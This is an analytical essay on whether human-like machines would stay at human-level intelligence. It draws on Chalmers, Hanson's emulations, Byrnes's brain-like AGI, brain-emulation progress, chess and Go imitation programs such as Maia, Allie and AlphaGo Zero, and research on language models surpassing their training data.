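Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts follow physical laws, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. He counts a system that behaves intelligently as AI whether or not it is conscious. Some critics objected that intelligence also needs a body and a culture. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that engineers can provide both, by simulating them or by putting the machine in a robot body among other intelligent systems.

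The limit claim conflicts with the second premise. Chalmers defends that premise by arguing that people will make AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, because a better learning algorithm or a longer training run tends to produce a more able machine. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible because, as Chalmers points out, better sex would not produce more intelligent babies.

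Emulation may not be extendible either. Engineers can improve a crude emulation by making it more accurate, but only until it matches the original brain's intelligence. After that, more accuracy only makes it a closer copy of the same person. This is one of the best arguments for a limit at human level, although Chalmers himself expects machines to surpass us. It supports the claim that a human-like machine would stay at human level by default.

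Chalmers thinks emulation would nevertheless lead to an extendible method. Emulated researchers on fast computers could design better machines. Scientists could learn how thinking works by experimenting on simulated brains, and engineers might modify the emulations themselves. In his reply to critics, he adds that the method need not be extendible without limit, because a small extension is enough to get from AI to AI+.

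Only some of these routes would refute the claim that human-like machines are limited to human-level intelligence. A modified emulation that surpassed everyone and still resembled a person would refute it. But if emulated researchers designed a superhuman machine that was nothing like a person, Chalmers's conclusion could be true while human-like machines remained limited to human level.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that more intelligent designers can build proportionately more intelligent machines. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be over a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers. But if the gain halves with each generation, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. They would do little to support the limit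 claim, though, because a machine 21% more intelligent than the most intelligent person would already be outside the human range.

### Running the same mind faster

By Chalmers's definition, a mind that has the same thoughts in less time is no more intelligent, so speed alone would not turn AI into AI+. Speed would still put a machine above the human range on tasks with a deadline. Deutsch accepts that technology could add speed and memory to a human mind.

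How much sooner a faster mind finishes a project depends on how much of the project is thinking. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the underlying point about computers in 1967, and it is now known as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)

Here w is the share of the original time that faster thinking cannot shorten, and s is how many times faster the mind thinks. For a five-year project that includes a year of waiting for experiments, w is 0.2. A mind that thinks 100 times faster does the four years of thinking in about 15 days but still waits a year for the experiments. It finishes the project in 1.04 years, about 4.8 times as fast.

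The table shows how many times sooner a project finishes.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinks 10 times faster | 100 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20.0 |
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The table probably understates the advantage, because a fast thinker can reduce the waiting. It has time to plan its experiments more carefully, and could run several at once where a person would run them one after another. If this cut the year of waiting to six months, the mind in the example would finish about nine times sooner. It could also work on other problems while it waited.

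Waiting would also slow a series of ever-faster machines. Chalmers quotes an argument that Yudkowsky made in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and the researchers are themselves programs running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings in four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop this before it reached infinity. Factories would slow it much earlier. If each new generation of chips takes six months to make, however fast the designers think, speed can't double more than twice a year. Even then, speed would double 12 times in the first ten years, making the researchers about 4,000 times faster.

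In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulated person, or "em", is proportional to its speed, probably up to at least a million times human speed. An employer could therefore run one em at 100 times human speed or 100 ems at human speed for about the same price. An em waiting for an experiment could switch to slower hardware to save money.

Fast minds might also wear out, because at 100 times human speed an em would have a century of experience in a year. Nobody knows whether a brain that evolved for one lifetime could go on learning for several, or would become forgetful and inflexible. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of subjective time. An earlier copy could replace an em that had become too old to learn, but it would lack everything the em had learned since the copy was saved. If the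 human brain can absorb only a limited amount of experience, a faithful emulation would have the same limit.

### What copying adds, and what it doesn't

Training a specialist takes about 25 years from birth, so training a thousand takes 25,000 years of human life. If the first specialist is software, producing the other 999 takes only the time to copy a file and enough computers to run the copies. Hanson told Gizmodo that one could train a single em (a brain emulation) to be a good lawyer and make a billion copies. Since the original could be the most suitable person in the world, he expects the typical em to be as capable as the best humans. The average could therefore rise to the top of the human range without any em exceeding that range.

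Amdahl's law also shows how much copies can help, if s is the number of copies and w is the share of the work that has to be done in sequence. If that share is 20%, a thousand copies finish a project about five times sooner than one would, and a million copies do hardly any better. Adding copies does not shorten the sequential steps, though faster minds could.

Copies also share blind spots. Suppose a problem requires an unusual idea, and each expert has a 1% chance of thinking of it. In a group of 1,000 experts whose chances are independent, at least one will almost certainly think of it (99.996%). If the group consists of copies of one expert who all think identically, the chance is still 1%. If it consists of 50 copies each of 20 different experts, the chance is 18%.

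Copying is no better at cancelling out errors of judgement. When many people estimate a quantity, the average is usually more accurate than a typical individual guess because some people guess too high and others too low. If every pair of estimates has errors with correlation r, then n estimates are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

When r is zero, a thousand estimates are worth a thousand. When r is 0.5, they are worth two, and so are a million.

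Copies are most alike when they are new, and they diverge as they study different subjects and work with different people. Even identical minds might try different ideas if chance plays a part in their thinking. Likeness does no harm in routine work, where a billion copies of a reliable lawyer could draft a billion reliable contracts. It matters more in research and in security. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, warn that a flaw in widely used software could let an attacker strike very many emulated people at once. A misleading argument that fooled one copy would probably fool the others too.

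### Enlarging and editing

Running a mind faster or copying it does not make its thoughts better. Designers would have to change the mind itself to get what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence, and Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt this would be easy.

Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that emulated people would have advantages over living ones, since they could edit their own code, try simulated drugs, and test each change on a copy that they could restore if something went wrong. But human brains did not evolve to be easy to modify, and Sotala and Yampolskiy think it may be hard to find a set of changes that would greatly improve one. They cite Yudkowsky, who compares the task to upgrading a living bird until it can carry passengers, while keeping it healthy throughout, which is much harder than working out the principles of flight and building a Boeing 747.

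The search for improvements might be difficult because they may depend on combinations of changes. Suppose researchers have a list of 1,000 possible changes to a brain. Trying each one separately takes 1,000 copies. If an improvement requires two changes at once, there are 499,500 pairs to try, and if it requires three, there are about 166 million combinations. Some side effects might appear only after months of subjective time. The trials would also be experiments on minds that behave like people and may well have feelings.

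Researchers who understood the brain could rule out most combinations in advance, but emulation is attractive partly because it requires much less understanding. Hanson compares it to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works. Someone who copies a brain this way may therefore not know how to improve it. This is probably the main reason to think that emulation would stop at human level.

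Even if great improvements are hard to find, some small ones probably exist, since people differ a great deal in ability despite having nearly the same design. If engineers emulated the most able person alive, almost any improvement would take the emulation beyond the current human range. Sotala and Yampolskiy's doubts are therefore a better argument against a vastly superhuman emulation than against a slightly superhuman one.

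Enlarging an adult mind presents another problem. The connections between an adult's neurons store decades of learning. Newly added neurons would have no such connections, and might disrupt the existing ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy think it is possible in principle to build an extension that uses the brain's own architecture and gradually becomes part of the mind, and that a person extended this way might remain roughly human-like. It would be simpler to start with a larger brain that had not learned anything yet, so that it could learn with all its neurons from the beginning. Brain-like AGI could be built this way, unlike an emulation of an adult.

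### Two ways of copying the human mind

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, expects people to build brain-like AGI rather than emulate individuals. His forecast differs greatly from Hanson's.

| | Hanson's ems | Byrnes's brain-like AGI |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers copy | One person's whole brain | The brain's way of learning |
| Knowledge at the start | Everything that person knew | Almost none |
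| Motives | That person's | Whatever designers install |
| Expected ability of each mind | About that of the best humans | Far beyond any human |

Hanson's ems stay human in character because they start as particular people and engineers change them very little. Their values could still shift. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argues that fast, cheap copying would make evolution a powerful influence on human values again. Ems who valued life even when it was hard or short would make more copies of themselves, and wages would fall as their numbers grew. But these ems would be selected from the range of characters people already have. Hanson thinks their economy could double every month, so on his account human-level minds would be enough to transform the world.

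Byrnes bases his forecast on a theory of the brain that Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls a remarkable synthesis of the research. In *Two subsystems*, one of his posts on brain-like AGI, he divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system.

The learning system makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex. It has an inborn structure but no inborn knowledge, so its first outputs are useless. Experience then adjusts billions or trillions of settings, probably the strengths of the connections between neurons, until the outputs become useful. The steering system is mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. It contains inborn reactions, such as shivering and vomiting, and sends rewards to the learning system. In Byrnes's simplified example, it rewards a squirrel for burying nuts and a person for gaining status,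 so two similar learning systems learn to do very different things.

The two systems process visual input separately. A mouse runs away when a dark shape expands above it, because the shape may be a bird swooping down. Its genes could not have linked this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns to recognise shapes only after birth, and nothing determines in advance which neurons will recognise which shape. The mouse therefore has a second, inborn detector in the brainstem, wired directly to the circuit for running away.

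This division would let engineers copy human learning without copying human motives. Byrnes thinks that to become intelligent, a brain-like AGI would need some human drives, such as curiosity and perhaps an inborn tendency to attend to people and language. Curiosity might be needed only at first. Once a machine had learned that new information helped it design solar cells, it would look for information anyway. Other human drives, such as love, guilt and the fear of spiders, would be optional. Designers could also add drives that no animal has, such as a desire to increase a company's bank balance.

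Byrnes cites high-functioning sociopaths as evidence that intelligence does not need the usual social instincts, since they seem to lack some of these instincts but understand the world well. This is only partial evidence, because sociopaths have many other human drives and grow up among people. If Byrnes is right, a machine could learn as people do without having the emotions that might hold it back, so the third premise of the limit claim would apply only to machines that also had human motives.

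In *Two paths forward*, from the same series, Byrnes describes two ways to make brain-like AGI safe. Designers of a "controlled" AGI would decide what it should want, such as to invent a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and try to give it that goal. Designers of a "social-instinct" AGI would work out which brain circuits produce human compassion and moral feeling, and install versions of them. They might leave out or weaken instincts such as rage and lust for power. The machine would then form its own goals, as people do.

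A social-instinct AGI would be much more human-like than a controlled one, but Byrnes still expects it to fall outside the human range in some respects. It probably would not grow up with a human body in a human community, and its designers would probably only partly understand our instincts. It could also have ten times as many neurons as fit in a human skull.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes lists several ways a brain-like AGI could surpass people. It could have more neurons, run faster, and care more about ideas and less about status and gossip. It could also have more of whatever makes human geniuses exceptional, and its copies could merge what each had learned. He thinks getting from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence might take 30 person-years of research or less.

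His reason is that a brain-like AGI would not get its abilities by imitating human text, so it would not run out of examples at human level. He compares it to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learned several board games in the same way. Bringing such a program up to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but taking it far beyond any human requires very little more. As with AlphaGo Zero, the comparison is weaker where practice is hard to get, but it shows that human level need not be a natural stopping point for a machine that learns for itself.

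Byrnes also considers an objection in the style of the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Designers could use extra neurons and speed to make up for their machine's weaknesses before it reached human level. Suppose the first brain-like AGI to match a person needed ten times as many neurons and ten times the speed. The easy improvements would already be used up, and progress beyond human level might be slow. Byrnes replies that there would have to be some other obstacle that took a very long time to remove, and he can't think what it would be. This reply is weak because, as he says himself, nobody knows how the cortex works. But even if the objection is right, progress could still continue past human level, only more slowly.

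Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be the first superintelligence because he believes language models will never reach superintelligence. If he is wrong about language models, people might build a different kind of superintelligence first, but this wouldn't affect his arguments about what a brain-like machine could do.

### How close is brain emulation?

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI or emulated a human brain. The fullest recent survey of emulation is the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). Its executive summary lists three abilities needed to build an emulation: recording the brain's activity, mapping its wiring and modelling it on a computer. Of the three, mapping has advanced furthest.

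| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | How well simulations match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system (1986) | No convincing digital worm |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole adult brain (2024) | Good for some simple responses |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex (2025) | Some activity, but not a mouse's behaviour |
| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of cortex (2024) | No emulation |

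The roundworm shows that a wiring map is not enough to reproduce a brain. Scientists have had a map of the worm's nervous system for forty years, but it does not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. It also leaves out the chemicals that spread between neurons and change how they behave.

Simulating the fruit fly's brain has been more successful. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the wiring map to simulate the whole brain. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. They made similar predictions about how flies groom their antennae, and most of the predictions they tested in living flies were correct. But the model gives all its neurons the same basic properties and leaves out learning and most of the brain's chemistry. It can predict a fly's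 immediate response to a taste or a touch, but cannot reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to brain emulation is now a lack of good data rather than computing power. In 2025, the Allen Institute and researchers in Japan used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's whole cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, but they had no neuron-by-neuron wiring map to base the simulation on, because none exists. Nobody has recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain, either. Zanichelli and colleagues think that faithful emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies, bees and small fish, may be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars or less. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

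Larger brains are far more expensive to map. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse's brain would cost $200–300 million and keep 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Having people check the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. At the same cost per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $9–26 trillion. Nearly all of that would be for human checking, so the cost could fall enormously if AI took over the work.

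The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that emulating a human brain is likely a few decades away. Most current forecasts put superhuman AI much sooner. Unless advanced AI speeds up emulation, the first superhuman machines will probably not be emulated people.

### Which parts of the limit claim survive?

The claim that human-like machines would be limited to human intelligence is strongest for an exact emulation of one person at normal speed. It would have that person's abilities and would gain new ones only by learning, as the person could have done. Chalmers's point about extendible methods explains why making the emulation more accurate would not make it more intelligent. So one version of the claim, that a human-like machine would stay at human level by default, holds at least for emulations. It doesn't hold for Byrnes's machines, because engineers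 would choose the size of such a machine's brain before it learned anything, and they would have no particular reason to match ours.

The version of the claim that says a human-like machine could not exceed human level is much harder to defend. An emulation run 100 times faster would still think in the same human-like way, but it would outperform everyone on any long task that was mostly thinking. A defender could answer that the claim is only about the quality of thought. Nobody has yet improved an emulated mind, and Sotala and Yampolskiy's doubts about editing lend this answer some support. But those doubts rest largely on how little we understand the brain, so they will weaken if neuroscience advances.

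Even if the default version is true, it offers little reassurance, because the extra steps are easy. Once someone had emulated one good scientist, they would need only more and faster computers to turn that emulation into a thousand fast ones, without any new discovery about the mind.

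## Have machines built or trained to resemble people stayed at human level?

Nobody has emulated a scientist's mind, so the evidence on whether such machines would be limited to human levels comes from machines that resemble people less closely. Cognitive architectures such as Soar and ACT-R copy the organisation of the human mind. Some game-playing programs copy human behaviour, including mistakes. Language models learn from human writing, but their internal design draws little on psychology. The cognitive architectures and these game-playing programs have mostly stayed within the human range, largely because their designers wanted them to. Language models have exceeded it in some fields.

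### Programs with a human-like architecture

ACT-R and Soar are similar in structure, but according to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), ACT-R's main goal is to model human behaviour, while Soar's is to build general AI agents with complex abilities.

A psychologist who writes an ACT-R model of mental arithmetic wants it to take as long as people take and to get the same sums wrong. A model that answered instantly and never made a mistake would be a failure. The theory's account of memory shows how modellers arrange this. In its simplest form, the time needed to recall a fact is:

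T = F / (t₁^(−½) + t₂^(−½) + …)

Each t is the number of seconds since one occasion when the model met or used the fact, and F is a constant. If F is 0.2 seconds, a fact that the model met once, 100 seconds ago, takes 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 seconds to recall. A fact that it met four times, each about 100 seconds ago, takes half a second. If too much time passes without practice, the model can't recall the fact at all.

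In the ACT-R architecture, practice speeds up recall and delay slows it down. Modellers set the overall speed with a scaling factor, F, which they choose so that the program's recall times match people's. If F were a hundred times smaller, the program would remember faster than any person but still learn and forget in the human pattern. ACT-R models recall at human speed because modellers set them to, so their speed isn't evidence of whether the design could go faster.

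Matching human performance is useful in practice. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) mentions uses of cognitive architectures in education and aviation, including an ACT-R model of why some people learn an air traffic control task better than others. An engineer predicting whether a tired controller will miss a warning needs a simulated controller that misses warnings when a tired person would.

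Soar's designers had more reason to aim for high performance, but their best-known system, TacAir-Soar, still had to behave like a person. It flies military aircraft in simulated air combat. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) describes its knowledge as organised into more than 450 subtasks, sometimes nested over ten deep, so that "fly a patrol" leads to "intercept that aircraft", then to a choice of attack, and so on down to single manoeuvres. Each simulated pilot can perceive only what a pilot in a real aircraft would sense. This makes the simulation realistic, but it also prevents the system from gaining an easy advantage over human pilots by using information they wouldn't have.

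Rosie, the Soar system that takes instruction in English, can also learn to control a mobile robot that fetches packages and patrols buildings, its developers write in The Conversation. People are still much better than Rosie at nearly everything it does.

Programs built on cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar generally fall far short of human ability. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) warns that they show only some of the abilities the architectures are supposed to have. Programmers wrote much of their knowledge by hand, and nobody has trained one on anything like the scale of a modern language model. Their poor results could come from a limit in the human design or from a lack of knowledge, but a limit at human level would not explain why they stop so far below it.

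*OpenCog Hyperon* says that its design draws on human cognitive science but does not emulate the mind in detail, and "as a result is not bound to human levels" of rationality or creativity. Hyperon has not reached human level, so surpassing it is still an aim. Someone who believes that machines modelled on the human mind would be limited to human levels could also point out that Hyperon's designers expect to surpass people by departing from the human design.

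### Maia and its successors

Chess is convenient for studying imitation because ratings measure skill precisely. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. On the chess website Lichess, the average rating in 2020 was about 1525.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict which chess move a person will make. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in a single rating band, and the bands ranged from the 1100s to the 1900s. Maia predicted up to 53% of moves correctly. Stockfish, then the world's strongest chess program, matched at most 41% of human moves, and Leela, a program that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46%. Each Maia network was most accurate for players at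 or near the level it had learned from.

Weakening Stockfish, a superhuman chess program, did not make it play more like a weak human player. Websites had long weakened it by limiting how many moves ahead it could look, but the strongest version available was still the best version for predicting the moves of even fairly poor players. A machine can therefore play at human level without playing like a human, and in chess the two require quite different engineering.

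A lack of training did not keep Maia's networks at human level. Each was trained on 12 million games, which would have been enough for Leela to go from random moves to a superhuman rating of 3000. Maia used the same kind of network as Leela, but its training rewarded it for matching the move a person had made, whether good or bad.

Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues say in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each Maia network plays above the level of the players it learned from. They compare playing against Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

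*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that can imitate players at any level. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) raised prediction accuracy to 57.1% with Maia-3. They also put the same basic design into Leela, where it added more than 100 rating points to a program that was already far stronger than any human. One architecture can thus produce a network that imitates a beginner or one that beats Stockfish in tournaments, depending on what the network learns to do.

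A network that imitates weak players may still have the information it needs to play well. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied positions in which the chess network Maia-2 blunders when set to imitate weak players but finds the best move when set to imitate strong ones. Simple classifiers were trained to read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. They were about 96% accurate at every skill setting, so the network still represented threats at the weak settings but did not use them to choose its move. Retraining only the last layer, which turns the internal activity into moves, raised the share of best moves at the lowest setting from 14.4% to 82.8%. Maia-2 could already handle all these positions at its highest setting, so the retraining recovered hidden ability rather than creating new ability.

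### Adding thought to imitation

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a program could play like people at the highest levels. The program, Allie, learned from 91 million human games, including how long players thought and when they resigned. It then played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess.

| Program | Performance against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players |
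|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, imitation only | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, with search | 1196 | 2528 |

When it only imitated human moves, Allie played far worse than players rated 2500, roughly the level of a grandmaster, although it had learned partly from such players' games. Strong players work out the consequences of their moves, and a network that picks a move without looking ahead can't fully reproduce their play. So the researchers let Allie look ahead and judge the positions it reached using only what it had learned from human games. It looked further ahead in positions where it predicted a person would think for longer. With this search, Allie matched players rated 2500.

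Looking ahead made Allie nearly 400 points stronger against these opponents and slightly improved its predictions of human moves, from 55.7% to 55.9%. In the original Maia, looking ahead had made predictions worse by 5 to 10 percentage points. Allie is a small counterexample to the idea behind the limit claim's second premise, that greater ability always makes a machine less humanlike, though the comparison is with a weaker program and not with the best human players. Nobody made Allie superhuman, so the experiment does not show how long its strength and its likeness to human players would have kept increasing together.

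### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Google DeepMind's Go programs surpassed the best human players and kept improving. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts. It then improved through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results, whether or not a person would have reached them in the same way. The program played against itself, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games, starting from random moves.

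In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain how their program AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go. A neural network looks at a position, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. A search then uses the network to explore what might follow, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its first choices come closer to what the search found, and its estimates come closer to the game's result. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days.

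| Program | Learned from | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 | Human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | Self-play only | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | Self-play only | 3,055 |

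After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. A larger version that trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. When it played its first choice of move without any search, it was about as strong as the program that had beaten the European champion.

To find out what the human games contributed, the researchers trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture solely to predict human experts' moves. This network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals had developed, then dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. It also learned in a different order from human beginners, who learn early about "ladders", chases that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero learned these only late in its training.

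In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) say that the program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". But AlphaGo Master started from human games and still beat the best professionals without losing once. Starting from human games therefore doesn't keep a program at human level, provided that its later training rewards winning. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points higher than AlphaGo Master, which may mean that the human start held Master back slightly, though the two programs also differed in other ways.

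DeepMind extended the method with AlphaZero and then with MuZero, which learned without being given the rules. Developers have also continued to train networks to imitate people. According to *Matilda* (2026), the Go program KataGo now has a separate network that predicts the moves of human players of a given strength and historical period.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), in *Centaur*, tried to imitate people in psychology experiments generally, rather than in one game as Maia does. They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 experiments. The experiments included gambling games, memory tests and puzzles, all written out as text. In almost every experiment, the resulting model predicted the choices of people outside its training data more accurately than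 specialised psychological models did. It also predicted choices well in some experiments that differed from those in its training.

Critics doubt that this makes Centaur a model of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that a system can produce the same outputs as people by different means, and that artificial neural networks differ fundamentally from biological ones. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. It argues that Centaur includes no mechanism for how people think, and that the same training would probably work on any data with enough statistical regularity, including data not produced by people.

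In 2025, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could repeat as many as 256 digits, while people can usually repeat about seven after hearing them once. Training had made Centaur choose as people do in the experiments it was trained on, but had left the original language model's much larger working memory in place.

This supports the critics. It also means that a machine can behave like people across many tests while having other abilities far outside the human range. Centaur resembles people only in its behaviour, and only in areas its training covered, so neither its human-level choices nor its superhuman memory shows how a machine with a human-like architecture would perform.

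### Why predicting people need not mean being as good as people

Imitation learning means training a system to reproduce recorded human behaviour. Language models begin this way, by learning to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast amount of mostly human writing. One might conclude that such a model could do no better than the people who wrote the text.

A model trained to predict human writing is not necessarily limited to human ability, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a text that states a large number and then the two primes that multiply to make it. The author can easily choose the primes first and multiply them. To predict the primes from the number, a model would have to factor it, which may be beyond any person. Likewise, a chemist writes down what happened in the test tube, but a model has to know something about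 the chemistry to predict the report well. The training therefore rewards abilities that the people who wrote the text lack, but this doesn't show that a model will acquire them, and models certainly don't factor every number they are given.

A model can also surpass its teachers by combining them. Suppose thousands of chess players face the same kind of position, in which there are four plausible moves. The strongest player finds the best move 50% of the time. On average, the players find it 40% of the time and choose each of the others 20% of the time. A model trained on all their games will learn these average proportions.

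If the machine then picks moves in the same proportions as the players, it will be right 40% of the time, which is worse than the best player. But if it always picks the move to which it assigns the highest probability, it will be right every time, because the players' mistakes are spread over three moves and they choose the best move most often.

A setting called temperature moves a model between these two ways of choosing. At a temperature of 1, the model picks moves in the proportions it has learned. At 0.5, it squares those proportions, so the best move counts for 0.16 and each of the others for 0.04, and the model picks the best move 57% of the time. Close to 0, it nearly always picks the move with the highest proportion.

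Voting fails if people make the same mistake. Suppose one position in five contains a tempting trap that 50% of players choose, while only 30% find the best move.

| | Ordinary positions (80%) | Trap positions (20%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average player | 40% | 30% | 38% |
| Best player | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model that copies the proportions | 40% | 30% | 38% |
| Model that always picks the favourite | 100% | 0% | 80% |

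The last model beats every player it learned from, even though it falls into every trap. If traps made up more than half of the positions, the best player would beat it.

### Testing the idea

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with real chess games from Lichess. They trained small language models on text records of the games, leaving out players above a certain rating, and never showed the models a board or told them the rules. They then measured the models' strength against Stockfish at several levels.

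At a temperature close to zero, a model trained on players rated up to 1000 played at about 1450, which should give it a score of roughly 93% against the best players in its training data. A model trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. Lowering the temperature helped mainly by greatly improving play in a few positions, as one would expect if weak players each play sensibly for a while and then make a serious mistake at different points.

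A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The researchers think this is because its players differed too little from one another. They found that people's moves in common positions varied less in the games with a higher rating cut-off. Voting removes careless errors, and strong players make few of those. A player rated 1000 may be much like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player is not just a 2000-rated player who makes them. Allie's results fit this explanation. When its developers had it imitate 2500-rated players and always choose the likeliest move, it performed at only 2260 against players of that level.

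The researchers also caution that voting gives no evidence that a model could devise a solution that no human expert could.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied other ways a model might surpass its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places, gave simulated experts partial knowledge of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote.

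When 100 experts each got only 20% of the facts right but made different mistakes, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly, again through the effect of voting. A model could also succeed where voting would fail, if the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, a model trained on text from enough experts was right nearly every time, because most of the text on any subject came from people who understood it. Chatbots have benefited from this, and a single model can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky, though few people could teach all three.

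The hardest test required the model to combine facts known by different experts. If one expert knows who Mira's teacher is and another knows where that teacher was born, neither alone can say where Mira's teacher was born. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing a common answer. When it could write out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly. Abreu and colleagues note that none of this covers discovering new skills.

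### What reinforcement learning adds

Training a language model only to predict text does not favour a correct proof over a typical mistaken one, but reinforcement learning does. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or software that has to pass tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. The model gets the same reward for a correct answer whether or not a person would have used its method.

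For example, suppose a model solves a type of problem once in a hundred attempts. A thousand attempts give it about ten successes to learn from. If training raises its success rate to one in five, it may also begin to occasionally solve some harder problems that it almost never solved before, and those successes can train it further. AlphaGo Zero improved in much the same way, but it learned from searches and finished games instead of checked answers.

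The method requires someone or something to recognise a good answer, and the model has to find one at least occasionally. Go meets both requirements more easily than most work does. A model that always fails has no successes to learn from. A wrong reward is worse, because it trains the model to get better at the wrong thing.

Some researchers doubted that reinforcement learning gave language models any new abilities. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when allowed hundreds. This suggests that training had mostly made the models better at picking solutions they could already produce. The experiment used much less training than the strongest models have had since. Even if the same is true of those models, training that lets a machine reliably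 solve problems it used to solve once in a thousand attempts may be enough to take it past people, because a person would need several lifetimes to attempt a hard proof a thousand times.

### Where language models stood in late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that everyone who tried had failed to solve. One result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of statements can all be true at once, where each statement has the form "A or B or C" and each letter stands for a fact or its opposite. With 100 facts, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of true and false to check. Computer scientists had found faster methods than checking them all, but the worst-case time for every method still grew exponentially, meaning that each additional fact multiplied it by a roughly constant factor. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no method could avoid this.

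*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) presents a method for solving 3-SAT in less than exponential time, which refutes the exponential time hypothesis. Each additional variable multiplies the time by a factor that shrinks towards 1 as the number of variables grows. An internal version of Anthropic's Claude model found the core of the method without human input. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis, with a proof that a computer checked line by line.

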